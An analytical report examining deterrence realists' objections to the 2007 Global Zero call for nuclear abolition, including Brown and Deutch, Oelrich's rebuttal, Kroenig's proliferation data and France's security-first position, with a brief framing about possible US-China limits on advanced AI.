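# Deterrence realists' critiques of the Global Zero movement, and whether they apply to AI restraint

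## What did the four statesmen propose in 2007, and who objected?

The Global Zero movement to abolish nuclear weapons began in January 2007, when four former senior American officials endorsed that goal in the *Wall Street Journal*. Its supporters define abolition, or nuclear zero, as every state giving up all its nuclear weapons, with inspectors verifying that it has done so. The movement is named after a campaign group that started almost two years later, but it was always broader than that group. Retired ministers joined it, then serving governments and, in 2009, an American president.

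A number of strategists and former officials objected, as did the French government. This report calls them "deterrence realists" because they held that rivalry between states is lasting and that nuclear deterrence restrains it, although only some of them belong to the realist school of international relations. Their arguments also bear on artificial intelligence. Some people propose that the United States and China agree to stop or sharply limit the development of the most capable AI. Under such an agreement, as under nuclear disarmament, two rivals would give up a source of power and inspect each other, and each would know that the other could start again.

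Calls to abolish nuclear weapons date from the 1940s. In 1946 the Truman administration proposed putting all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) under international control, but the Soviet Union refused. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disarmament Redux* (2008), people in Washington then came to associate disarmament with communist propaganda, and abolition remained nearly taboo among foreign-policy officials even after the Cold War.

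### Deterrence and the treaty

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs the gain, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group, explained in *A Rebuttal to Brown and Deutch Op-Ed in the Wall Street Journal*, a polemic on the abolitionist side. For example, a Soviet leader who thought of seizing West Berlin had to consider that he might lose Moscow.

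The threat of retaliation works only if the victim can still carry it out after taking the first blow, which is called a second-strike capability. Missile submarines are the standard example, because an attacker who destroys every airfield and silo on land still has to find the submarines at sea. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* that arsenals can shrink to very small numbers without changing military relations between states, as long as they stay at or above the second-strike level. If he is right, cutting an arsenal from five thousand warheads to a few hundred would save money but leave those relations intact, while eliminating the last few hundred would change them.

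Under extended deterrence, a nuclear state promises to defend its allies with its own nuclear weapons, as the United States does for Japan, which has none. This promise gives allies less reason to build such weapons themselves. In *The Illogic of Zero*, Bruno Tertrais (2010) warned that countries such as Japan and Turkey might reopen debates about building their own if they came to doubt the American commitment.

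The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968, published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), is the governing law. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, and it has stayed out. Parties other than these five promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, accept inspections, and keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

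Article VI commits each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on measures towards ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and towards nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty of "general and complete disarmament under strict and effective international control". Washington and Moscow, for instance, can cite their talks on cutting warheads as compliance.

How much the article demands is in dispute. The four statesmen wrote that the nuclear powers had agreed to divest themselves of their weapons over time. Tertrais answered that the article obliges all parties, nuclear or not, to negotiate on three separate matters, with no order of priority among them. His reading is closer to the operative words, which concern negotiation and set no date for a result. But the statesmen's goal does have a basis in the treaty's preamble, which lists the elimination of nuclear weapons from national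 arsenals among the things the parties desire.

### The article of January 2007

George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, both Republicans, had been secretaries of state, Shultz under Ronald Reagan and Kissinger under Nixon and Ford. The two Democrats were William Perry, who had been Bill Clinton's secretary of defense, and Sam Nunn, who had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their article followed a conference at Stanford's Hoover Institution about the 1986 Reykjavik summit, where Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed getting rid of all their nuclear weapons but failed to agree.

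In *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, Shultz, Perry and colleagues (2007) wrote that nuclear weapons had been essential to international security during the Cold War as a deterrent. They argued that the end of the Cold War had made Soviet-American deterrence obsolete. They conceded that deterrence was still relevant for many states, but wrote that relying on nuclear weapons for it was becoming "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective".

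The four statesmen thought nuclear deterrence was becoming more hazardous because the number of nuclear states was growing. North Korea had just tested a bomb, and Iran was refusing to stop enriching uranium. Washington and Moscow had spent years building safeguards against accidents, misjudgments and unauthorized launches, and had learned from errors that happened not to be fatal. New nuclear states would start without that experience, and the four doubted that anyone could reproduce mutual assured destruction among many enemies at once without greatly raising the risk that nuclear weapons would be used. They attributed deterrence's declining effectiveness more to terrorists, whom they placed "conceptually outside the bounds of a deterrent strategy", since a group without territory offers little to retaliate against.

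This is a claim about a trend, so sixty years of peace between the great powers do not refute it. Evidence that new nuclear states behave as cautiously as the old ones would count against it, and Waltz claimed to have such evidence. The terrorism half is a weaker argument for zero. Tertrais pointed out that preventing nuclear terrorism depends on guarding fissile material, which can come from reactors as well as weapons.

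The four wanted the United States to begin by working with the leaders of the other nuclear states to make abolition a joint enterprise. They then listed eight steps:

1. Change the Cold War posture of deployed weapons, so that leaders have more warning time and an accidental or unauthorized launch becomes less likely.
2. Keep reducing nuclear forces substantially in every state that has them.
3. Eliminate short-range nuclear weapons of the kind that armies station forward, near a possible front.
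4. Win the Senate's consent to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, and work for ratification by other key states.
5. Secure all weapons, weapons-usable plutonium and highly enriched uranium to the highest possible standard.
6. Get control of uranium enrichment, while guaranteeing reactor fuel at a reasonable price.
7. Halt the production of fissile material for weapons worldwide, phase highly enriched uranium out of civil trade and remove weapons-usable uranium from research facilities.
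8. Redouble efforts to settle the regional conflicts that give rise to new nuclear powers.

None of the eight steps is abolition, and a person could support them all and still want to keep a few hundred warheads permanently. The four argued that other states would not see the steps as "fair or urgent" unless governments embraced the vision of abolition, and that nobody would think the vision realistic unless the steps followed. They were thinking mainly of the non-nuclear states, which had grown sceptical of the nuclear powers' sincerity and would have to accept tighter inspections and outside control of enrichment. Much of the later dispute is about whether the steps and the goal are linked in this way.

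The article set no deadline and included no draft treaty. It drew attention mainly because of who signed it. Paul Nitze, another veteran of Cold War policy, had advocated nuclear disarmament in a newspaper in 1999, but hardly anyone responded.

### The sequel, the campaign and the president

A year later, on 15 January 2008, Shultz, Perry and colleagues (2008) published *Toward a Nuclear-Free World*, a programme aimed mostly at the United States and Russia, which held close to 95 percent of the world's warheads. They wanted the two governments to extend the monitoring and verification provisions of the 1991 strategic arms treaty before it expired in December 2009, give leaders more time to decide on a launch, discard any surviving plans for massive attack, and cooperate on missile defence. They now reported general support from Madeleine Albright, James Baker, Colin Powell and other former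 secretaries and security advisers. They also had a recent example of what can go wrong from August 2007, when the US Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country and nobody knew for 36 hours that the warheads were missing.

The four statesmen compared abolition to the top of a very tall mountain, not visible from where the world then stood, and urged governments to climb to where they could see it. They wrote only one sentence about breakout, in which a state races to regain the banned weapons before others can respond. In it, they called for the world to build a consensus on how to deter or respond to secret attempts. That is thin, given how much of the case against abolition concerns breakout.

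The four men pursued their proposal through the Nuclear Security Project, which *Toward a World without Nuclear Weapons* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2024) dates to 2007. Global Zero was a separate organisation with a more definite demand. It began in Paris on 9 December 2008 by announcing that one hundred political, military, business and civic leaders had signed a declaration for a binding, verifiable agreement to eliminate all nuclear weapons "by a date certain" (Global Zero, 2008). Russia and the United States would make deep cuts first, the other nuclear states would join them in phased reductions to zero, and international management of the nuclear fuel cycle would guard against new weapons programmes.

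Global Zero's early supporters included Jimmy Carter, Gorbachev and Desmond Tutu, and its aim, according to Scientific American's *No nukes*, was to eliminate nuclear weapons within 25 years. Brookings' *The Vision of Nuclear Disarmament* (2010) reports that by 2010 the group wanted treaty negotiations to begin no later than 2019. In a poll of 21 countries that Global Zero published, 76 percent of respondents favoured an agreement to eliminate nuclear weapons on a timetable, after being told that all countries would be monitored for compliance. The figure therefore measures support for a ban with working inspections, which the critics doubted anyone could provide.

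Government policy came third and was the most guarded. In *Remarks in Prague, Czech Republic*, delivered on 5 April 2009, Barack Obama (2009) committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons, but said this would not happen quickly, "perhaps not in my lifetime". He promised a new strategic arms treaty with Russia, a push to ratify the test ban and an effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. In the same passage he said that as long as nuclear weapons existed, the United States would keep an effective arsenal and guarantee the defence of its allies, including the Czechs, a policy known as extended deterrence.

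The objection to declaring nuclear abolition as a goal at all applies to all three proposals. Objections to a treaty with a fixed date apply to Global Zero but largely not to Obama, who named no date.

### The critics

Harold Brown and John Deutch answered first, in the same newspaper, on 19 November 2007. Both had served Democratic presidents, Brown as Carter's secretary of defense and Deutch as Clinton's CIA director. They argued that declaring the goal would not change the mind of any state that wanted a bomb and might weaken a deterrent that still had value. But they also wrote that the United States could safely go down to the lowest number that deterrence requires, probably "considerably below the present stockpile of over 8,000 weapons". FAS also favoured cuts but, noting how vague this was, suggested that ten weapons might be enough, or twenty to be safe.

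France objected as a state with its own arsenal to defend. In a March 2008 speech, *Presentation of « Le Terrible » Submarine in Cherbourg*, Nicolas Sarkozy (2008) praised the country's newest missile submarine as a symbol of France's resolve to remain "master of its destiny". France's position was that disarmament depends on security conditions and cannot outpace them. In the same speech, he announced a cut to fewer than 300 warheads. Analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2008) attributed the cut mainly to a new estimate of what deterrence requires, with budget savings a lesser motive. Tertrais, who worked at a research foundation in Paris, shared many of the official doubts but spoke only for himself.

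Waltz argued in 2010 that nuclear weapons had kept the peace between the major powers and that abolition would remove the cause of that peace. He came to the subject from theory, as the leading structural realist. He explained war and peace mainly by the distribution of power among states with no government above them, and much less by the character of their rulers. Scott Sagan, in *Sagan Responds*, the other half of that exchange, thought Waltz exaggerated the peace-inducing effect of nuclear weapons. On whether the United States would accept fewer weapons, Waltz wrote, "Sure; we have far more warheads than deterrence requires." *A TNI Classic*, The National Interest's introduction to the debate it ran, also reports that he called smaller arsenals prudent.

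Thomas Schelling was an economist who studied bargaining between adversaries and helped found deterrence theory. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he credited the "completely unexpected combination" of the four statesmen with starting the first serious discussion of abolition since the 1960s. He then asked what a world without nuclear weapons would be like, and answered that a dozen or more states would have hair-trigger plans to rebuild them (excerpted in Marginal Revolution, *A world without nuclear weapons?*, 2009). This is an objection to abolition, not to reductions short of it.

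Tertrais was the most uneasy of the group about deep cuts. He feared that China might be tempted to seek parity if the United States cut its arsenal to, say, 1,000 weapons. The others could have accepted much of the statesmen's list. They disagreed with the abolitionists about the last few hundred weapons, and about whether it helps to announce in advance that those will be eliminated too.

The reductions that both camps wanted have since stalled. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (SIPRI, 2026) put the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counted about 9,745 of them as available for use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. France is now adding warheads too. New START, the treaty Obama had promised in Prague, expired in February, which left the United States and Russia without a bilateral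 limit on strategic arms for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen in November, but *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported no timetable for it and no plans for arms control talks.

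## Does declaring zero as the goal do good or harm?

The four statesmen and most of their critics favoured smaller arsenals, but they disagreed about the value of announcing in advance that the cuts should end at zero. Brown and Deutch thought the announcement would achieve nothing and do some damage. They wrote that "the goal, even the aspirational goal, of eliminating all nuclear weapons is counterproductive", a line Perkovich (2008) picked out for reply in *Getting to Zero*. Governments often declare goals they have no prospect of reaching soon, and the usual complaint is that such declarations are empty. Brown and Deutch were making a stronger claim, so they had to show that declaring this goal would do harm.

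### The argument of *The Nuclear Disarmament Fantasy*

Their case, in the article of 19 November 2007, runs roughly like this:

1. A state that seeks nuclear weapons does so because it believes they will make it safer.
2. An American declaration about eliminating nuclear weapons in the distant future does not directly change that belief, and neither does anything else the United States does to its nuclear forces.
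3. The declaration will therefore not stop a new weapons programme, and it will not persuade North Korea, Iran, India, Pakistan or Israel to end an existing one.
4. American nuclear weapons still add to American security and international stability, because they deter.
5. Declaring that they will go puts that contribution at risk.
6. So the declaration has a cost and no benefit.

Pakistan is an easy case for the realists. A speech in Washington endorsing zero would not make a Pakistani general fear the Indian army any less, and a promise about the distant future gives him no reason to close a plant. Terrorists, whom Brown and Deutch mentioned in a parenthesis, are an even easier case.

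But the word "directly" leaves a gap in the argument. The four statesmen expected the goal to work through the governments that vote on sanctions, admit inspectors and control exports, not by shaming Tehran into stopping. Nunn said in Berlin in June 2008 that the United States could not stop the spread of weapons without the cooperation of other nations, and could not get that cooperation "without the vision and hope" of a world rid of them. Arms Control Today's *Time for a Systematic Analysis*, a survey of the debate by the Princeton astrophysicist Christopher Chyba, sets his words beside those of Brown and Deutch, who are talking about states like Iran rather than the nations whose cooperation Nunn wanted. Even if steps 1 to 3 are correct, the conclusion does not follow until someone shows that the indirect benefit is also missing, or is smaller than the cost.

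Their article is vague about the harm. One possibility is that allies would conclude from the declaration that American protection will end some day. Another, which worried Tertrais, is that a government pledged to abolish its arsenal would struggle to staff and fund it in the meantime.

Both men objected to declaring zero as the goal. They were not defending the stockpile as it stood, and they wanted the United States to work hard to prevent the further spread of nuclear weapons.

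Brown made a longer case that winter in "New Nuclear Realities", an article in *The Washington Quarterly*. He warned that non-aligned states (the mostly developing countries that stayed outside the Cold War blocs) could cite the failure to reach zero as a reason not to help strengthen the rules against proliferation. He also compared the goal with the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments including those of Germany, Italy and Japan renounced war as an instrument of policy. He wrote that the pact "became a substitute for difficult actions or an excuse for not taking them", a judgment Tertrais quoted with approval.

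The comparison with the 1928 pact is clever but loose. The pact contained no inspections, penalties or programme of work, so governments could easily sign it and do nothing. The statesmen's article listed eight steps, several of them tedious and expensive, such as securing highly enriched uranium around the world. After Obama adopted the goal in 2009, his administration negotiated a new arms treaty with Russia and, in June 2010, got the Security Council to tighten sanctions on Iran. Those actions don't suggest that the goal had become a substitute for effort. Brown's warning about excuses has a different weakness, which is that a government looking for an excuse could already cite Article VI. The United States had accepted that article almost four decades earlier, so a new declaration would have added little.

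### Oelrich's rebuttal

Ivan Oelrich answered Brown and Deutch for FAS. He misnamed their article "The Nuclear Disarmament Fallacy", but he quoted it at length and criticized it almost sentence by sentence.

People tend to treat the existing arsenals as safe and abolition as a gamble, so they demand a stronger case from abolitionists. Oelrich began by replying that the existing arsenals are a gamble too, because only Russia's nuclear forces threatened the existence of the United States, only American forces threatened Russia's, and both countries kept thousands of warheads ready to launch at all hours. He was right, and neither position should be favored by default. But the danger he described comes from large forces on high alert, so it counts heavily against the 8,000 warheads of 2007 and much less against the smaller force that Brown and Deutch were prepared to accept.

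Oelrich's main complaint was that they never explained what they meant by deterrence, including who is to be deterred, from doing what, and by what threat. He argued that the number of warheads needed to deter an attack depends on what the attacker hopes to gain. Most people assume that if Russia fired a thousand warheads at the United States, the United States would need a thousand to fire back. But if losing one city would outweigh whatever Russia hoped to gain, the threat of one warhead is enough to deter it, and the other 999 would serve only as revenge. He also went through the usual targets. Power stations and refineries can be destroyed with conventional weapons. Missile silos that still hold their missiles are targets for a first strike, which is a different purpose from deterrence.

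This is his best argument, and it succeeds against the article as written, since a reader cannot weigh "the value that nuclear weapons continue to contribute" without knowing what they prevent. But if a dozen weapons would deter, that is a reason to keep a dozen, not to go to zero. Oelrich seems to have seen this, because he closed by offering a compromise: work out honestly how many weapons deterrence needs, go down to that number, and he would wait a year before asking for zero again. Brown and Deutch had also proposed going down to the lowest number deterrence requires, so on that point the two sides disagreed only about what the number was.

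Oelrich then turned to their claim about other states' motives. He called their opening premise, that a state seeking the bomb believes it will improve its security, true only because it is a tautology. This is a mistake, and it led him to miss the better objection that states can want nuclear weapons for reasons other than security. Stephen Rademaker, an assistant secretary of state under George W. Bush and a sceptic of disarmament, attributed the Iranian and North Korean programmes to a hunger for power and prestige. The premise is probably false for some states, at least in part.

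Oelrich's better objection was that Brown and Deutch seemed to contradict a common defense of the American arsenal, that it keeps Japan, South Korea and Taiwan from building their own bombs. If so, American nuclear policy has a powerful effect on other countries' nuclear decisions, and Brown and Deutch had said it has none. They could fairly answer that they were writing only about states that already want the bomb, and Japan does not. But that answer narrows their claim considerably, because it leaves open whether American policy affects how many states come to want the bomb.

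Oelrich found a similar asymmetry in the way they explained arsenals. In their account, America must keep its nuclear weapons because other countries have them, yet America's weapons don't affect whether others build theirs. He called this "curious", but then gave a sensible explanation that resolves the contradiction. India and Pakistan watch each other, while Iran and North Korea fear American conventional forces, so the number of American warheads matters little to them. Oelrich concluded from this that American nuclear weapons are no proper answer to Iranian or North Korean ones, but that does not follow. A state may build a bomb because it fears American tanks and aircraft, and Washington may still want a nuclear threat to deter it from using that bomb.

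In the FAS rebuttal, Oelrich imagines that the United States, Russia and China have decided to eliminate their nuclear weapons, and North Korea then starts a programme. China, its only ally, tells it privately that this is unacceptable. Oelrich thought such advice would carry particular weight from a country that had just given up its own arsenal. He was pointing to influence that the word "directly" does not rule out, since the pressure on North Korea comes through a third state. But his example involves great powers that have disarmed, or at least firmly decided to, so it gives little support to a declaration that is decades from being fulfilled.

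Brown and Deutch had dismissed any link between American weapons and terrorists. Oelrich objected that a terrorist group would most likely get a bomb by stealing one, or the material for one, from a state's weapons programme. That is a good reason to have fewer weapons and guard them better, but governments can do both without declaring zero as the goal. Oelrich also thought it inconsistent to say that America cannot give up the bomb while everyone else must. Waltz avoided this inconsistency, since he welcomed some spread of nuclear weapons. The charge does not refute Brown and Deutch, because a double standard can be in a country's interest, but it does describe how their position looks from countries such as Brazil and South Africa.

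### States that want the bomb

Most of the evidence supports Brown and Deutch's narrow factual claim that American disarmament does not sway determined proliferators. Tertrais pointed out that from the late 1980s the nuclear powers cut their arsenals massively and scrapped whole categories of weapon, the original five stopped testing, and Western governments gave nuclear weapons a smaller role. He wrote that none of this had any impact on the programmes of India, Iran, Iraq (before 1991), Israel, Libya (before 2003), North Korea or Pakistan. Events in 2009 seemed to support his view. North Korea tested a long-range missile hours before Obama spoke in Prague and a nuclear device seven weeks later, and in September Iran admitted to a secret enrichment plant at Qom.

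Iraq before 1991 hardly belongs on the list, because most of the cuts came later. A more serious problem is that the list includes only states that continued their programmes and leaves out those that stopped. Argentina and Brazil moved away from nuclear weapons in the same period, as Chyba noted in Arms Control Today, and South Africa dismantled the half-dozen bombs it had built. Scheinman (2021) pointed out that there were as many nuclear-armed states as thirty years before, since North Korea had joined the group and South Africa had left it, although forecasters in the 1960s had expected 20 to 25. None of this shows that the cuts caused the restraint. South Africa's white government, for example, did not want its successors to inherit a bomb.

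The political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, compared the size of the American nuclear arsenal with other states' decisions to seek nuclear weapons. An earlier version of the study, reprinted in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nonproliferation and Disarmament* (2013), describes his method. For every year from 1945 to 2000, he recorded whether each state without nuclear weapons began to explore, pursue or acquire them. Over that period, the American arsenal grew from six warheads in 1945 to a peak of 31,255 in 1967. He used a statistical model to estimate how much each factor raised or lowered the risk that a state would take such a step in a given year. The model accounted for wealth, industrial capacity, military rivalries, security guarantees, type of government and openness to trade. It also accounted for most programmes having started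 early in the nuclear era.

The size of the American arsenal made no statistically significant difference at any of the three stages. Industrial capacity and having a military rival did. Kroenig also looked separately at states that were not American allies. The United States had an average of 18,912 warheads in the seven cases in which one of these states acquired the bomb, and 18,444 in the 4,930 country-years without an acquisition. In the published article, Kroenig extended the data to 2011 and again found no relationship.

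This is good evidence that trimming the stockpile from, say, 5,000 warheads to 3,000 does not discourage proliferators, but much weaker evidence about the effect of declaring zero as the goal. Kroenig measured warheads, and a government can cut thousands of them while making clear that it intends to keep the rest permanently. His data include hardly any years in which an American president was actively promoting abolition, and the American arsenal was very small only while the United States was building it up. Acquisitions are also rare (nine in all, including two by allies), so the lack of a significant result does not rule out a moderate effect.

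Still, the case studies agree with the statistics. *Nonproliferation, Security, and the Future U.S. Nuclear Posture* (2008) sided with Brown and Deutch, arguing that regional fears and American conventional strength drive proliferation more than American nuclear policy does. After the Gulf War of 1991, India's army chief reportedly drew the lesson "[d]on't fight the Americans without nuclear weapons". Arms Control Today cites the remark and reports a near-consensus among American commentators that the details of American nuclear policy had little direct influence on Iran or North Korea. If this is right, giving up American nuclear weapons while keeping the world's strongest conventional forces would not remove such states' main motive for seeking nuclear weapons.

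The exceptions are states whose rival is a nuclear power. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, examined the arguments on both sides and found that neither holds everywhere. Indian officials and scholars, for example, often say India needed the bomb because China had it. Chinese disarmament might have changed that, though an American declaration would not have. The example does not contradict Brown and Deutch, who wrote only about what the United States does, but it does count against extending their point into a general rule that the nuclear powers' behaviour is irrelevant.

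### Allies under the umbrella

Some critics feared that moving towards zero would produce new nuclear states among America's friends. Rademaker told the House Armed Services Committee that the traditional risk of proliferation came from wealthy, advanced countries that wondered why they had no bomb, and that the American arsenal had been the most powerful tool for reassuring them. Kori Schake of the Hoover Institution agreed that reliable American guarantees had done the most to prevent proliferation. She said that most of the thirty or so countries with the science and industry to build nuclear weapons are close American allies that have chosen not to. A State Department advisory board had warned in 2007 that weakening the American nuclear umbrella could set off a cascade of new nuclear states in East Asia and the Middle East.

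There is good support for the claim that guarantees matter, but the evidence goes against the critics on whether allies care how many warheads are behind them. Kroenig identified four formal allies that began to pursue nuclear weapons: France in 1954, South Korea in 1970, and Argentina and Brazil in 1978. The American arsenal averaged 19,167 warheads in those years, against 17,920 in the years when allies did not take that step. If big arsenals reassured allies, the first figure should be lower. The American arsenal was smaller on average when the two allies that acquired the bomb did so, Britain in 1952 and France in 1960, but that is largely because Britain tested so early. Kroenig, who is not an abolitionist, declined to conclude that a larger arsenal reassures allies better.

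A research project led by Knopf found that allies are reassured by the quality of their relations with Washington, the extent of defence cooperation and the existence of channels for consultation. He reported this in the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, a summary of his article for policymakers. Recent experience fits his finding. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) describes a weakening umbrella and the risk that more states will build nuclear weapons as a result. American disarmament cannot be the cause, because the United States is not disarming. It has approved almost a trillion dollars of nuclear modernisation, by the Quincy Institute's count.

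An ally might not care whether the United States has 5,000 warheads or 1,000, yet still object to its having none. Nobody has tested that, since nobody has come near zero. But Brown and Deutch said that declaring zero as the goal would itself do harm. Obama declared that goal in Prague in 2009, with reassurances to allies, and no American ally responded by starting a weapons programme. Before the speech, Australian and Japanese diplomats had told interviewers that they wanted progress on disarmament, while other officials of the same governments stressed the importance of the American nuclear umbrella. Either their ministries disagreed with one another, as Chyba remarked, or they saw no conflict between the umbrella and the early steps of disarmament.

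### States whose help is needed

Most countries are neither seeking nuclear weapons nor relying on an ally's for protection, but stopping a proliferator takes their cooperation. They can help by accepting the Additional Protocol, which gives International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors wider access at short notice. They can also forgo their own uranium enrichment, tighten export controls, or vote for sanctions and then bear the cost. Perkovich, disagreeing with Brown and Deutch, argued that these states would not support stronger rules without a clearer commitment to abolition.

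Some states without nuclear weapons have linked their cooperation on non-proliferation to progress on disarmament. South Africa complained in 2005 that states were treating the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an "à la carte menu", pressing new duties on countries without weapons while neglecting disarmament. South Africa's cooperation matters because it keeps more than 300 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from its old programme. In 2008 a commission that advised the IAEA, led by the former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo, warned that many states were reluctant to accept the Additional Protocol or give up highly enriched uranium without progress on disarmament. Deepti Choubey interviewed foreign ministry officials from sixteen non-nuclear states for the Carnegie Endowment. When asked how the nuclear powers could best show their commitment, they put the test ban first, then a ban on producing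 fissile material for weapons, and further stockpile cuts after those.

Such claims are easy to make, and Chyba advised caution about them in Arms Control Today. Diplomats may blame American policy for decisions that their colleagues in the energy or defence ministry made for quite different reasons. Choubey's interviews should also disappoint abolitionists. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Are New Nuclear Bargains Attainable?* (2008), an account of a discussion of her report, she warned that Washington misreads the politics when it offers a step such as ratifying the test ban in return for new restrictions on others. The non-nuclear states regard that step as long overdue, so they do not think they owe anything for it.

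Kroenig doubted that the link exists. When he wrote in 2012, Washington was trying to get South Korea to join an embargo on Iranian oil. South Korea would lose 9.4 percent of its oil supply by joining. He thought leaders in Seoul would weigh the Iranian threat, their alliance with the United States and the damage to their economy, but probably not the number of American warheads. In his published article, he found no relationship between the size of the American arsenal and either votes on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council or the supply of sensitive nuclear technology to states without the bomb. The South Korean example is persuasive about warhead numbers. The voting data are a limited test, because the Council has only ten rotating members at a time and much non-proliferation cooperation, such as accepting inspectors, happens outside it.

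Knopf made the best case for a link. He listed the ways the nuclear powers' behaviour might affect other states, through security, bargaining, norms, domestic politics and psychology, and judged how plausible each was, though he did not run a statistical test. He judged fairness the most powerful influence. Research in psychology shows that people react strongly when they think the other party has broken a bargain, and they may withhold cooperation even when they lose something by it. A government might therefore refuse to help enforce the treaty even if it strongly opposed its neighbour getting the bomb. In Knopf's account, non-nuclear states also pay less attention to the number of warheads than to signs that the nuclear powers intend to keep their weapons indefinitely, which would explain why warhead counts predict so little. He expected a renewed commitment to disarmament to have a positive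 but modest effect.

The closest thing to an experiment is the change in American policy between two conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members. In 2005, under Bush, the members failed to agree on any new step. In May 2010, after Obama's Prague speech, the signing of New START and a review that reduced the role of nuclear weapons in American strategy, all 189 members adopted a final document. It encouraged every state to accept the Additional Protocol and underlined the importance of discussing international control of nuclear fuel. Sagan (2011), in *After the Nuclear Posture Review*, relied on the judgement of Harald Müller, a political scientist in the German delegation, who thought the result would have been impossible without Obama's embrace of abolition and the policies that followed it. In support of this view, Egypt, speaking for the non-aligned states, restrained Iran when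 it tried to derail the conference in its third week.

Two later developments point the same way. Indonesia's foreign minister told the 2010 conference that the new American and Russian steps were encouraging and that his country would now ratify the test ban, which its parliament did in December 2011. Indonesia's ratification mattered because it is one of the 44 states that must ratify before the ban can take effect. Also in 2011, the 46 governments that export nuclear technology replaced a vague rule about showing "restraint" with conditions. A state buying enrichment equipment must have accepted the Additional Protocol or, until it does, a suitable regional system of accounting and control. In his testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Sagan cited the new rule as a sign of growing cooperation from Brazil and South Africa. The regional alternative suited Brazil, which already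 had such a system with Argentina.

Critics were unconvinced. Rademaker told the same hearing that three and a half years of Obama's presidency had produced no evidence for the theory and many instances of reduced cooperation. Christopher Ford, who had handled non-proliferation diplomacy under Bush, conceded in New Paradigms Forum's *The Incoherence of "Disarmament versus Nonproliferation"* that the "atmosphere" had improved, but saw no change in stated positions, let alone in behaviour. He noted that the non-aligned states had unanimously endorsed Iran's reading of the treaty in Tehran. The Security Council vote of June 2010 also gives him some support. Less than a fortnight after the conference ended, Brazil and Turkey, two states without nuclear weapons, voted against new sanctions on Iran that Russia and China backed.

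Ford overstated his case, because Indonesia did change both its position and its behaviour. But the gains were small, and it is hard to say how much the declared goal contributed to them. The Americans also secured the 2010 document by supporting a conference on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, which Egypt had demanded. Obama was a new and popular president who followed an unpopular one. He also declared the goal while signing a treaty and revising American doctrine, so nobody can tell what the declaration alone would have achieved. Sagan is least convincing where he credits the American review with softening Russia's nuclear doctrine, because Russia had approved that doctrine in February 2010, two months before the review came out.

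Since then, the arms control treaties have lapsed, and the Quincy Institute reports that Russia and China, which used to support sanctions against proliferators, now obstruct them. The Belfer Center described relations among the major nuclear powers in 2025 as increasingly hostile, with Russia making nuclear threats over Ukraine and China expanding its arsenal. That hostility may explain both the end of arms control and the loss of Russian and Chinese help. An abolitionist could instead attribute the loss of help to reduced progress on disarmament, and the timing fits. But this explanation is less likely, because Russia and China are themselves nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so resentment at the unkept promises of Article VI can hardly be their motive.

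## Why did France put security before disarmament?

Brown and Deutch objected to declaring zero because of how the declaration would affect other states' behaviour. The French government was more concerned with the order of events. It held that states could give up nuclear weapons only after the world had become much safer, and it doubted that announcing the goal in advance would help. France also had its own arsenal, so its officials were stating policy as well as opinion.

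### The official position

Sarkozy turned to disarmament near the end of his Cherbourg speech. "When international security improves, France draws the consequences," he said, giving the end of the Cold War as his example. France had since closed the plants that made fissile material for its bombs, dismantled its Pacific test site, scrapped its land-based nuclear missiles and cut its missile submarines by a third. But he said the basis of disarmament was "reciprocity". He wanted China and the United States to ratify the test ban and every nuclear power to dismantle its test sites. He also wanted talks on two new treaties, one to end the production of fissile material for weapons and another to ban short- and intermediate-range ground-launched missiles.

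Sarkozy never mentioned a world without nuclear weapons. In *France and Nuclear Disarmament*, Tertrais (2008) called this omission a clear difference from the British stance.

Two years later, the Socialist deputy Danielle Bousquet asked in *Question écrite n° 74717* whether the government intended to support Global Zero's work and its goal. The Foreign Ministry replied sixteen months later, in July 2011, without saying yes or no. It noted that its secretary general had attended Global Zero's conferences in 2008 and 2010, described France's approach as "realistic and concrete", and set out what would have to happen first.

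France based its position on Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The ministry wrote that France promotes general and complete disarmament, which must go along with a better strategic context, for instance in the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the build-up of conventional arms. General and complete disarmament usually means that every state gives up all its forces except those it needs to keep order at home, so nuclear disarmament would be delayed for a very long time if it depended on this condition. French leaders had made the same connection for years. In 1998, Prime Minister Lionel Jospin said that France would need nuclear weapons until general and complete disarmament had come about.

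If Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no order of priority, as Tertrais himself argues, it cannot make general and complete disarmament a precondition for nuclear disarmament. France's position has better support in the preamble, which refers to eliminating nuclear weapons pursuant to a treaty on general and complete disarmament. However, the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament as well as pursue them. Tertrais replies that this opinion created no additional binding duty.

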